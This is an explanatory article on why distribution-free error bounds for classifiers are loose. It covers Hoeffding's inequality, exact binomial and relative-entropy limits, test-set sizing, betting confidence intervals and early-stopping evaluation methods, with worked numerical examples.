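# Why distribution-free error bounds for classifiers are loose, and what they still certify

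## What an error bound for a classifier promises

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into categories, such as e-mails into spam or not spam, or X-rays into healthy or ill. Engineers usually build one by fitting it to labelled examples, then want to know how often it will be wrong on new inputs. They cannot observe that rate directly, but they can count mistakes on a finite sample and use the count to calculate an upper limit on the rate, called an error bound. A bound is distribution-free if it holds whatever the inputs look like and however hard they are to classify, so long as the examples come independently from one source.

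If a classifier makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 labelled examples that its developers never used to build it, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on its error rate, at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula, gives about 2.2%. Both bounds are above the observed 1%, but a tighter calculation or more examples will shrink the gap. For large neural networks, many bounds that use the training data are at or near 100%. A bound no better than the error of random guessing is called vacuous. People call both kinds of bound loose and often confuse the two problems, but a bound of 1.2% or even 2.2% is still useful, unlike a bound of 100%, which gives no information about the error rate.

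The true error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a new example. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, writes it as Pr(c(x) ≠ y), where c is the classifier and (x, y), an input with its correct label, is drawn from an unknown distribution D. Because D covers labels as well as inputs, identical inputs can have different labels. For example, two patients with identical scans may differ in whether they are ill, in which case no classifier can have zero true error.

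Test error is the fraction of mistakes on examples that played no part in choosing the classifier, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Training error is the fraction of mistakes on the examples used for fitting, and it is usually lower than the true error. The generalization gap is true error minus training error. Nobody knows the true error, so practitioners use the test error in its place. If the same classifier errs on 0.2% of its training examples, its estimated gap is 0.8 percentage points. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) rearrange the definition to say that true error equals training error plus the gap, an identity they call tautological yet important. True error can be high because either term is large. In an example they report, an image classifier with about 1.6 million adjustable parameters made no mistakes on its 50,000 training images and got between 86%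 and 89% of test images right, so its entire test error of 11% to 14% came from the gap. A classifier that guesses at random on both sets has a gap of zero but is useless because its training error is high.

All this assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same D. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and says that every result rests on it. In his example of forecasting rain, consecutive days are not independent draws because today's weather resembles yesterday's, but days spaced well apart may be close enough to independent. Someone has to judge this case by case, because there is no formula for it.

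### What is random and what is fixed

In the statement "With 95% confidence the true error is at most 1.2%," the 95% describes the rule that computes a ceiling from a random sample. The rule has at least a 95% chance of producing a ceiling at or above the true error. This is different from a 95% chance that this particular classifier's true error is at most 1.2%. The classifier is fixed before the test, so its true error is a fixed but unknown number, and only the sample is random. Another draw of 10,000 examples might have produced 93 mistakes, or 112, and each count would have given a different ceiling.

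In its exact form, the rule discards every error rate at which the sample would contain 100 or fewer mistakes less than 5% of the time, and reports the largest remaining rate as the ceiling. That 5% is the failure probability δ, the chance over the draw of the sample that the ceiling falls below the true error. The confidence is 1 − δ. The tester chooses δ in advance, and a smaller δ makes failure less likely but raises the ceiling.

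Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory of confidence intervals in 1937, held that before the sample is drawn, one may speak of the probability that the limits will enclose the unknown value. Once the sample has fixed the limits, the value either lies between them or doesn't, so that probability can only be one or zero. He justified using such limits by how often they are right in the long run. A statistician who applies the method at 99% will be right in about 99% of cases, even if the cases don't resemble each other. Neyman imagined a thousand different problems, each with its own unknown. So a testing office that bounds the error of spam filters one week and tumour detectors the next, always on fresh samples and at δ = 0.05, should expect at most about one bound in twenty to be wrong, though it won't know which.

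In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) use the term "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for the mistake of treating a procedure's success rate as the probability that a particular result is right. Their deliberately silly example estimates an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger, the interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity; otherwise it is empty. This is a valid 50% procedure, since the interval contains the average half the time. Yet anyone who sees a particular interval knows for certain whether it contains the average.

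Real error bounds are less absurd, but the same thing can happen with them. Suppose a firm has a thousand classifiers, each with a true error of exactly 1.3%, and tests each on its own fresh 10,000 examples. The ceiling will fall below 1.3% for no more than about fifty of them, as guaranteed. Three or four will make 100 mistakes or fewer, and their ceilings will all be wrong, at 1.2% or less. The guarantee still holds over all thousand tests, but it doesn't protect someone who looks only at the best results.

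The distinction sometimes makes little numerical difference. Assigning a probability to this classifier's error being below 1.2% requires a prior distribution, which *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, treats as a further assumption beyond those behind the confidence interval. Someone who initially thought every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would, after seeing 100 mistakes in 10,000, put 95% probability on a true error below almost exactly the same 1.2%. But the distribution-free bound doesn't need that assumption, which is badly wrong for the firm with a thousand mediocre classifiers. Without any prior, the bound supports the conclusion that either the true error is at most 1.2% or the sample was a lucky draw of a kind that comes up less than one time in twenty. The statistician Bowley, suspecting a "confidence trick",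 pointed out this either-or when Neyman first presented confidence intervals.

Training in statistics doesn't seem to prevent the misreading. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues reviewed about a dozen studies of how people interpret confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants in total. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged whether six statements about an interval were true. All six were false, but only about 2% of participants rejected them all, and experience made practically no difference. The reviewers note that some questionnaires in this literature were faulty, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

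### A learner who has to convince a verifier

Langford describes an error bound as a game in which a learner has built a classifier and wants to show how much it has learned to a reasonable but unconvinced verifier, who wants evidence. The rules depend on which data the verifier uses, and this explains most of the difference between tight bounds and vacuous ones.

For a test-set bound, the learner commits to a classifier. The verifier then draws fresh examples, counts the mistakes and computes the ceiling using only that count, the sample size and δ. The verifier doesn't need to know whether the classifier is a neural network with a billion parameters or a simple handwritten rule, or how many failed attempts came before it. But the learner must settle on the classifier without knowledge of the test examples. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes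 a current arrangement of this type. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a programme that tests AI models on data their developers cannot access, partly to keep test material from leaking into training sets.

A training-set bound uses one sample for both jobs, fitting and checking, so the learner sees the data before choosing. That would wreck the guarantee if nothing else constrained the choice. With enough candidates to pick from, one of them will fit any given sample by luck. The learner therefore has to commit to something earlier. In the version Langford treats first, the Occam's razor bound, the exchange runs like this:

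1. The learner sends the verifier a "prior" P, a list of weights over all the classifiers that might be chosen, adding up to at most one.
2. The verifier draws the examples and passes them to the learner.
3. The learner picks a classifier c, using the data in any way at all.
4. The verifier counts c's mistakes on those same examples and computes the ceiling with δ × P(c) in place of δ.

Langford keeps the quotation marks around "prior" because the weights need not express anyone's beliefs. They divide δ, the allowed probability of failure, among the classifiers. By the union bound (the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances), the total risk of a wrong ceiling is at most δ, whichever classifier the learner chooses. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025) set out the same two protocols in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*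 and also require that the prior be chosen before the data are seen.

Choosing a classifier after seeing the data can loosen the bound only slightly. If the 100 mistakes had come from 10,000 training examples, and the learner had given this classifier a weight of one tenth in advance, the verifier would use δ = 0.005 instead of 0.05, and the upper bound on the true error would rise from about 1.2% to about 1.3%. Langford gives a smaller example, in which a forecaster that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, its true error lies between 0.30 and 0.47 if those were test days, and between 0.26 and 0.51 if they were training days and the forecaster had a prior weight of one tenth.

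Bounds for large networks are usually much looser, because these networks have so many possible settings that each one typically gets only a tiny weight, and the bound rises as the weight shrinks. Langford wrote in 2005 that training-set bounds were often too loose for analytical use, and Guan and colleagues still described many of them as generally loose twenty years later. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) reports certificates computed from training data for language models adapted to judge whether another model's answers are safe. A certificate is a computed bound offered as a guarantee, together with the assumptions it needs. On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, a standard method of adaptation got a certificate of 1.000, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. A heavily compressed adaptation lowered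 the certificate to between 0.169 and 0.226, but raised test error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. Training-set bounds can therefore be informative for large networks, but getting a usable one here required a restricted kind of classifier, and it is still far looser than a bound from a test set of that size would be.

Training-set bounds are still useful because examples held out for testing cannot be used for training. Langford notes that for some combinations of problem and learning method, training on the extra data would reduce the true error from 0.5, the level of random guessing, to zero. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) reports a less extreme case from experiments with little data. Holding out 60% of the examples gave the tightest bounds in the comparison, but the resulting classifiers had roughly double the true error of those trained with a competing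 training-set method. A tighter bound may not be worth that loss of accuracy, though this is mostly not a problem when labelled data is plentiful.

### Three ways a bound can disappoint

Looseness is the most visible flaw in an error bound and the least dangerous. If a classifier's true error is 1%, an upper bound of 2.2% is correct, and so is an upper bound of 100%. Someone who relies on a loose bound will be too cautious and may reject a classifier that was good enough, but they will not underestimate its error.

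Broken assumptions are worse, because the bound looks the same as when they hold. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists three conditions that together suffice for inferring true error from an observed score: the evaluation data are independent of the model, they are i.i.d., and there are enough of them. Having too few examples only widens the bound. If either of the other two conditions fails, a calculated ceiling of 1.2% can be unjustified. The data are not i.i.d. if, for example, the 10,000 examples are frames from fifty videos, so that one confusing video produces two hundred mistakes. They are not independent of the model if the developers tried forty classifiers on the test set and kept the best one. Collecting more data with the same flaw does not help. The paper notes that weaker conditions are sometimes enough, though the bounds may then have to be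 much wider.

A bound can be tight and valid and still not measure the errors that matter to the user. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test examples are patients with a disease, and the classifier labels everyone healthy. It makes 100 mistakes, so its true error is at most 1.2% with 95% confidence, yet it misses every sick patient. The bound limits the average error rate over the whole distribution, but a hospital needs to know how often the classifier misses patients in the small group that has the disease.

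The choice of population matters as much as the choice of mistake. If only the 10,000 test examples matter, the error is exactly 1% and no bound is needed. In its 2026 publication AI 800-3, NIST estimates benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy separately. ExecutiveGov explains the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance on a broader population of similar questions. An error bound concerns generalized accuracy, and only for the population that the test examples represent. Lamb and colleagues accordingly tie their certificates to one fixed setup. If the supervised model, its instructions, or the mix of user questions changes, the old certificate still holds for the old distribution, but the judge needs a new one for the new distribution.

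## Hoeffding's inequality and the size of a test set

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that, on n fresh examples, luck alone puts the test error well below the true error. For any margin ε, such as 0.01 for one percentage point,

Pr(true error ≥ test error + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side depends on the number of examples and the margin, but not on the classifier or the data. Wassily Hoeffding published the result in 1963 in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*. The inequality covers sums of any independent quantities that stay within known limits. Counts of mistakes are the simplest case, which Chernoff and Okamoto had already proved, according to *Concentration-of-measure inequalities* (Lugosi, 2004).

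### The derivation

Write p for the true error. For each test example, let Z be p − 1 if the classifier errs and p if it is right. Z is zero on average, and adding up the n values of Z gives n × (true error − test error). So the test error falls short of the true error by ε or more exactly when this sum, S, is at least nε. Lugosi bounds the chance of that in four steps, given here for the case of mistakes:

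1. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a level a with probability at most its average divided by a. S can be negative, but e^(sS) cannot, for any positive number s. Hence Pr(S ≥ nε) ≤ e^(−snε) × E[e^(sS)], where E[ ] means the average over all samples the tester might have drawn.
2. Since S is a sum, e^(sS) is a product of n factors e^(sZ), one per example. The examples are independent, so the average of the product equals the product of the n averages.
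3. By Hoeffding's lemma, each of those averages is at most e^(s²/8), whatever p is. The whole bound is now e^(−snε + ns²/8).
4. The number s is still free. The exponent is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals −2nε².

Step 3 replaces the actual distribution with the worst one. The exact value of E[e^(sZ)] depends on p. Lugosi's proof treats its logarithm as a function of s. This function and its slope are both zero at s = 0, so its second derivative determines its value everywhere else. The second derivative always has the form q(1 − q) for some q between 0 and 1, so it is at most 1/4. Replacing it with 1/4 everywhere gives an upper bound of s²/8 on the logarithm.

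At s = 0 the curvature is p(1 − p), the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome. For a classifier with a true error of 1%, this is 0.0099. The lemma uses 1/4, the variance of a fair coin flip, for every classifier, which is about 25 times too large in this case.

Markov's inequality in step 1 also loosens the bound. For a classifier with a true error of 50%, the assumed variance of 1/4 is exact, yet on 10,000 examples a limit with a nominal 5% chance of failure would fail only about 0.7% of the time. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, recounts that nobody improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Talagrand supplied some missing factors. For an accurate classifier, though, assuming a variance of 1/4 loosens the bound far more than Markov's inequality does.

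The derivation assumes that the test examples are independent, but not that they all come from the same distribution. If half the test examples come from one hospital and half from another, the limit applies to the average of the two error rates. Hoeffding also showed that the inequality holds for sampling without replacement. A tester can therefore draw 10,000 different scans at random from an archive and bound the error rate over the whole archive.

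### From the inequality to a limit on true error

Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to the failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the one-sided test-set bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

A classifier that makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 test examples has an observed error of 1%. At 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00, and the square root of 3.00/20,000 is 0.0122, so the upper limit on the true error is about 2.2%. This limit is loose because the 1.22-point margin would be the same for five mistakes or four thousand. A classifier with a true error of 2.2% would make about 220 mistakes on such a test, and its chance of making 100 or fewer is below one in a billion billion. Hoeffding's inequality shows only that this chance is at most one in twenty. An exact calculation lowers the limit to about 1.2%.

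A tester who wants both an upper and a lower limit on the true error can allow each a failure probability of δ/2. By the union bound, the test error and the true error then differ by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.36 percentage points. Someone deciding whether a classifier is safe enough usually needs only the upper limit, and can use the smaller one-sided margin.

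Hoeffding's inequality gives bounds much closer to the exact ones when errors are common. For Langford's rain forecaster, which was wrong on 38 of 100 days, the square-root formula gives a 90% interval of 0.26 to 0.50, compared with the exact interval of 0.30 to 0.47. The formula also works when graders give partial credit, as long as every score lies between 0 and 1. The exact binomial calculation doesn't, because it requires each outcome to be either right or wrong.

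As with any test-set bound, the classifier must be fixed in advance. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) repeats this condition when it states the one-sided rule. Otherwise, the choice of classifier depends on all the examples together, so its mistakes on them are no longer independent outcomes with probability p, and the derivation fails before step 3. Several classifiers can be tested if they are all chosen in advance, but the margin must be somewhat wider.

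### How many examples a given margin takes

The formula links the sample size, the margin and the failure probability, and Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, points out that fixing any two determines the third. Solving the two-sided form for the sample size gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

| Margin either way | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
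|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 265 | 726 |
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 | 2,902 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 6,623 | 18,136 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 | 72,544 |
| 0.1 point | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 | 7,254,329 |

The same test-set sizes apply to any yes-or-no score. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) lists the first three 95% figures in a table for a different task, measuring how often a language model ranks a preferred response above a rejected one. In its worked example, a model ranks 720 of 1,000 pairs correctly. Hoeffding's margin is then 4.3 points, so with 95% confidence, the model's rate on such pairs in general is between about 68% and 76%.

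The required number of examples is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the margin ε takes four times as many examples, and dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many. A better bound cannot remove this growth in general, because the typical random error in an average of n independent outcomes shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Certifying an error rate to within a tenth of a percentage point with Hoeffding's inequality takes 1.84 million labelled examples.

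Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra examples than narrowing the margin, because the required sample size depends on δ only through a logarithm. At a margin of one point, each tenfold cut in the failure probability adds about 11,500 examples, so going from a one-in-twenty chance of failure to one in a million takes less than four times the data. This slow growth comes from using an exponential in step 1. Applying Markov's inequality to the square of the sum instead gives Chebyshev's inequality, an older and simpler bound. With the same worst-case variance and a one-point margin, Chebyshev's inequality requires 50,000 examples at 95% confidence, under three times the 18,445 that Hoeffding's requires, but 2.5 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

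### Cheaper rules and what they assume

Many practitioners instead choose a test size with a normal approximation. For a large test size n, the test error roughly follows a bell curve centred on the true error p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) (Hsu, 2023, *Some uses of the binomial distribution*). The test error therefore falls within two standard deviations of p about 95% of the time.

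The chapter *Generalization in Classification* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares this method with Hoeffding's. Because p is unknown before the test, the chapter uses the largest possible variance, 1/4. A standard deviation of one percentage point then requires 2,500 examples, and fitting two standard deviations into one point requires 10,000. For Hoeffding's inequality, the chapter gives about 15,000, which comes from the one-sided formula. But the text describes a distance in either direction, which requires about 18,400. The chapter describes the two methods' results as fairly close but notes that the approximate ones are not "guarantees we can take to court."

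That caution is reasonable because the bell curve is accurate only in the limit of large samples. *A Survey of Old and New Results for the Test Error Estimation* (Anguita, Ghelardoni and colleagues, 2013) warns that the usual interval based on it can contain the true error rate much less often than its stated confidence. Still, when both methods assume the worst variance, the approximation reduces the number of examples needed by less than half. Assuming a smaller variance reduces it much more.

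Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) make that assumption in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* For a program that reads handwriting with an expected error of about 1%, they recommend a test set of at least 10,000 statistically independent characters. These could be 100 from each of 100 writers, though characters from one writer may share quirks and so may not be independent. They conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true error is at most 1.25 times the test error, so a test error of 1% gives a limit of 1.25%. Reaching the same limit with Hoeffding's one-sided formula would take about 240,000 characters, or 24 times as many.

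Most of the difference comes from the variance. A normal approximation with the worst-case variance of 0.25 would require about 108,000 characters. Using 0.0099, the variance for a 1% error rate, cuts this to about 4,300, so the recommended 10,000 leaves some room. The smaller variance also helps in comparing classifiers. Guyon and colleagues count a difference of 0.3 times the test error as significant, so they can separate a recognizer with 1% test error from one with 1.3%. Hoeffding's intervals, which extend 1.36 points either side of each error rate, would overlap almost completely.

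The recommendation is still used as a rule of thumb, n = 100/p, where p is the expected error rate. This makes the standard deviation of the measured error rate about a tenth of the error rate itself. Guyon (2003), in *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, used the rule to size the test sets for a machine-learning competition. One task was to tell cancer patients from healthy people by the proteins in their blood. A simple method had an error rate of about 15%, and 100/0.15 is 667, so she set aside 700 examples for testing. Some patients had been measured twice, and she averaged their two measurements to keep the examples independent. The best competitors also had error rates of around 15%, close to the rate she had assumed. The rule has less advantage over Hoeffding at 15% error than at lower error rates. With 700 examples, Hoeffding's one-sided margin is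 4.6 points, which is about twice the normal approximation's margin at 15% error and more than seven times its margin at 1%. Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024), in *Challenge design roadmap*, still recommend the rule to competition organisers.

The rule's weakness is that the tester must guess the error rate before the test. Suppose a tester expects 1% and collects 10,000 examples, but the true error is 0.1%. The classifier will make only about ten mistakes, so a few more or fewer will change the estimate a lot. The true error will exceed 1.25 times the test error about 22% of the time instead of 5%. The tester can avoid this by using the rule only to decide how many examples to collect, and then computing an exact binomial limit from the number of mistakes. That limit is valid whatever the true error is.

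## Why the exact binomial bound is tighter than Hoeffding's

For a classifier with k mistakes on n test examples, the exact upper limit on the true error is the largest p for which a run of k or fewer mistakes still has probability at least δ:

Σ (n choose j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) ≥ δ, with j running from 0 to k.

Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson limit, introduced in 1934. With zero mistakes, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n, and the limit is 1 − δ^(1/n). Otherwise no formula solves for p, but Thulin (2013) points out in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the limit is a quantile of the beta distribution, which most statistical software computes directly.

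For a classifier that makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 examples, the exact binomial upper limit on the error rate is 1.18% at 95% confidence, and Hoeffding's is 2.22%. Hoeffding's limit is looser because its derivation adds two inequalities, one of which accounts for most of the gap when mistakes are rare.

### From the exact tail to Hoeffding's formula

The first inequality is Chernoff's. For any p above k/n,

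Pr(k or fewer mistakes) ≤ e^(−n × kl(k/n, p)), where kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Here kl is the relative entropy, which is zero when the observed rate q equals p and grows as p moves away from q. Langford derives the bound by applying Markov's inequality to the same exponential as in Hoeffding's proof, but he keeps the exact average of the exponential for a right-or-wrong outcome, so the true p stays in the formula. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ limits the true error to the largest p with kl(k/n, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, which is 1.26% for 100 mistakes in 10,000.

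Chernoff's bound is loose only because Markov's inequality, which it relies on, is loose. A classifier with a true error of 1.26% would make 100 or fewer mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Chernoff's bound only shows that this would happen at most 5% of the time.

The second step is Pinsker's inequality, kl(q, p) ≥ 2(q − p)². Substituting it into Chernoff's bound changes the exponent to −2nε², which gives Hoeffding's formula. By Taylor's theorem, kl(q, p) equals (q − p)²/(2v), where v is the variance x(1 − x) at some error rate x between q and p. Pinsker's inequality replaces v with 1/4, the worst-case variance used in Hoeffding's lemma, although v is at most 0.0217 for error rates between 1% and 2.22%. At Hoeffding's limit of 2.22%, n × kl is about 43, while 2nε² is only 3.

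The table gives 95% upper limits for 10,000 test examples.

| Mistakes | Exact | Relative-entropy Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.22% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.20% | 1.32% |
| 100 | 1.18% | 1.26% | 2.22% |
| 1,000 | 10.51% | 10.75% | 11.22% |
| 5,000 | 50.83% | 51.22% | 51.22% |

With 100 mistakes, Hoeffding's limit is 1.04 percentage points above the exact one, and Pinsker's inequality accounts for 0.96 of those points. With 5,000 mistakes, the variance is 1/4, as Hoeffding's bound assumes, so Pinsker's inequality adds practically nothing and the difference comes from Markov's inequality.

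Langford's rain forecaster was wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, the relative-entropy interval for its true error is 0.27 to 0.50, barely narrower than Hoeffding's 0.26 to 0.50. The two are similar because the variance at a 38% error rate is 0.236, close to the maximum of 0.25 that Hoeffding's bound uses for every error rate.

At the other end of the table, where the classifier makes zero mistakes, Chernoff's bound is exact because e^(−n × kl(0, p)) equals (1 − p)^n. Hoeffding's limit there is about 41 times the exact one, and the ratio grows with the size of the test set, since the exact limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n and Hoeffding's only to 1/√n. Langford calls this kind of improvement functional, as opposed to an improvement in the constant.

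He also gives a formula for anyone without software to hand:

true error ≤ k/n + √(2(k/n) ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n.

This formula has the observed error rate k/n inside the square root, where Hoeffding's bound has a constant. For 100 mistakes in 10,000, it gives 1.30%, which closes most of the gap between Hoeffding's bound and the exact binomial bound.

### The width that no better formula removes

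The exact limit is still 0.18 points above the observed 1%. Thulin's approximation to it shows where those points come from. Writing q for the observed error rate k/n and z for the normal quantile (1.645 at one-sided 95%), the limit is roughly

q + z√(q(1 − q)/n) + (1/(3n)) × (2(1/2 − q)z² + 2 − q).

In the running example, the three terms are 1%, 0.164% and 0.015%. The second is the ordinary random error of a count, calculated with the variance estimated from the data. The third is a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers and their distribution is skewed when mistakes are rare.

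Langford calls the exact bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because, for any classifier with a large enough true error, it falls below that error almost exactly a δ share of the time. If a classifier's true error is 1%, its exact 95% limit on 10,000 examples falls below 1% only when the classifier makes 83 mistakes or fewer, which happens about 4.6% of the time. A rule that always gave a noticeably lower limit would fail more than 5% of the time, so it wouldn't be a valid 95% bound. The true error has to be large enough because even a classifier that makes no mistakes on the 10,000 examples gets a limit of 0.03%, so the limit can't be too low if the true error is smaller than that.

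The failure rate here is 4.6% rather than 5% because mistakes come in whole numbers, and a cutoff of 84 would push it above 5%. A tester can use the remaining 0.4 percentage points by adding a random draw to the calculation. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) describes this randomised Clopper-Pearson interval as optimal for counts, and the ordinary version as the best without extra randomness. Randomising would tighten the limit here by at most 0.011 percentage points, and two testers with identical results would report different limits. Shorter exact methods also exist for two-sided intervals, but Thulin finds that they have odd properties. With the shortest of them, a 90% interval may extend outside the 95% interval from the same data.

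The rest is sampling noise, which only more examples can reduce. If the classifier made 400 mistakes on 40,000 examples, the exact limit would fall to 1.09%.

### Scores that are neither right nor wrong

When graders give partial credit, the loss on each example can be any number between 0 and 1, and the exact calculation no longer applies. The relative-entropy bound still applies, and Foong, Bruinsma and Burt (2022) wrote out a proof in *A Note on the Chernoff Bound for Random Variables* because they thought this was not well known. The bound still applies because an exponential curve is convex, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the straight line joining its two ends. Among all losses with average p, the one that is always 0 or 1 therefore has the largest average exponential, and the relative-entropy bound, which holds for that loss, also holds for the rest. Hoeffding's name is attached to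 the weaker bound, but his 1963 paper already contained the sharper one, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) note in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*.

But the relative-entropy bound still treats the losses as if they were all 0 or 1. Suppose a thousand essays have an average loss of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If every loss were 0 or 1, the same average would give a standard deviation of 0.4.

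Empirical Bernstein bounds use the spread in the data instead. In the version by Maurer and Pontil, which Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, set out, the interval extends on each side of the average by

σ̂√(2 ln(4/δ)/n) + 7 ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the observed losses. For the essays at 95% confidence this is 1.96 points, against Hoeffding's 4.29. More than half of the 1.96 comes from the second term, the price of not knowing the variance in advance. It shrinks quickly as n grows but hurts in small samples. On ordinary right-or-wrong data the method has little to recommend it: for 100 mistakes in 10,000 its one-sided limit is 1.36%, worse than Chernoff's.

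Betting intervals do better. For each candidate value m of the average loss, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each example in turn that the average is not m. Each bet can depend on the earlier examples. If m is the true average, the game is fair, so the gambler's expected money stays at one unit, and by Markov's inequality the gambler reaches 1/δ units with probability at most δ. The interval excludes every m against which the gambler reaches 1/δ units (20 at 95% confidence).

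Suppose the candidate average loss is m = 0.5 and the gambler bets that losses will be lower, so each answer multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + (0.5 − loss). If every answer has a loss of 0.2, the money grows by a factor of 1.3 each time. After twelve answers, one unit has become about 23, which is enough to exclude an average loss of 0.5.

Shekhar and Ramdas show that, as the sample grows, a betting interval with suitable bets is at least as narrow as a Bernstein interval computed with the true variance. They also derive a lower bound on the width of any valid interval, and show that the betting interval's width is within a factor of two of that bound, apart from a logarithmic term.

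Voráček and Orabona found a remaining inefficiency when the sample size is fixed. A gambler with one round left who needs to double the money should stake everything, and one who has reached the target should stop. Hoeffding's inequality corresponds to a gambler who does neither, but makes the same size of bet in every round and sometimes passes the target of 20 units, then falls back below it. Their STaR method recalculates each bet from the rounds left and the factor still needed. They prove that applying STaR to Hoeffding's bets never widens the interval and sometimes narrows it.

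This reduces the slack in Markov's inequality, which is also what makes Chernoff's bound looser than the exact one. Markov's inequality is loose when the final amounts are spread out. If the gambler always ends with either nothing or exactly 1/δ, the inequality becomes an equality, and the test wrongly excludes the true average with probability exactly δ. In the simulations, the recalculating gambler nearly always ended with one of those two amounts.

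The proof of near-optimal width gives a weaker result than the simulations. It covers a simpler version that doesn't recalculate, and it gives a margin of about √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard errors. At δ = 0.05 that is 2.45, compared with about 1.64 for the exact binomial limit, so the theorem still includes the slack from Markov's inequality. In experiments with 1,000 right-or-wrong outcomes, the recalculating version stayed very close to the optimal randomised interval. Its interval was often shorter than the ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval, which is the best method without randomness. This is probably because the bets depend on the order in which the examples arrive, and that order serves as a random draw.

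### Stopping a test early

All the limits so far, except those from betting, assume that the tester fixes n beforehand. Someone who recomputes an exact 95% limit after every hundred examples, and stops the first time it falls below 2%, has many chances to get a wrong answer by luck. Betting avoids this problem because, in a fair game, the chance that the gambler's money *ever* reaches 1/δ is also at most δ. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas can therefore update their intervals after every example and let the tester stop at any time, for any reason.

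Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, asked how many examples a test of this sort must use. For a margin ε, they prove that a number proportional to

(ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε))/ε²

is enough, and that no method valid for every model and every bounded loss can get by with a smaller order of magnitude. Apart from constants, the only addition to Hoeffding's sample size is the double logarithm, which pays for watching the results as they come in. It grows extremely slowly: it is about 1.5 for a one-point margin and 2.2 for a margin of a hundredth of a point.

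Those are worst-case limits, and their method is designed to do better on real benchmarks. It uses the answers already graded to group questions with similar losses, then draws the next question from the group that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. The main reported result is that it needs 20 to 40% fewer questions on three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions.

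That figure depends heavily on the comparison. The baseline grades the whole benchmark and reports Hoeffding's margin. The method saved 30 to 40% on MMLU and on a mathematics benchmark when the tester accepted a margin one and a half times as wide. But a tester willing to accept that margin from the start could grade a random 44% of the questions, apply Hoeffding's formula once, and save 56%. The fair comparison is at the baseline's own margin, where the method saved 5 to 10%. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's text beats a rival's, it saved only 10% even at the wider margin.

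The guarantee may also not hold, because it covers groups fixed in advance, while the method learns its groups from the same answers it uses to compute the interval. *CELEUS* (2026) tested this on synthetic data, with 50 runs of 1,000 trials each, and Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw no failures in their own experiments, but on the real benchmarks they checked only whether the interval contained the model's average over the full dataset.

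*CELEUS* restores the guarantee by returning to a betting process. A small language model first predicts the loss on every question. The method then concentrates grading on questions where it estimates the prediction error is largest, and divides each correction by the probability of picking that question, which keeps the estimate unbiased. To reach an interval five points wide on three datasets, it needed between 3,156 and 5,840 graded examples, 54 to 62% fewer than the 6,889 to 15,336 needed by a standard betting method that picked examples uniformly.

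With a test of fixed size, Hoeffding's formula gives an interval five percentage points wide from 2,952 random examples, fewer than *CELEUS* used on any of the datasets. If the error rate is around 10%, Thulin's formula for the exact interval requires 593. So when the tester knows the desired width in advance, a fixed-size test is simpler and needs fewer examples. Stopping early helps when nobody can know beforehand how much precision the decision will need. For example, twelve answers may be enough to tell whether a model errs more than half the time if it is very good or very bad, but thousands may not be enough if its error rate is 49%.

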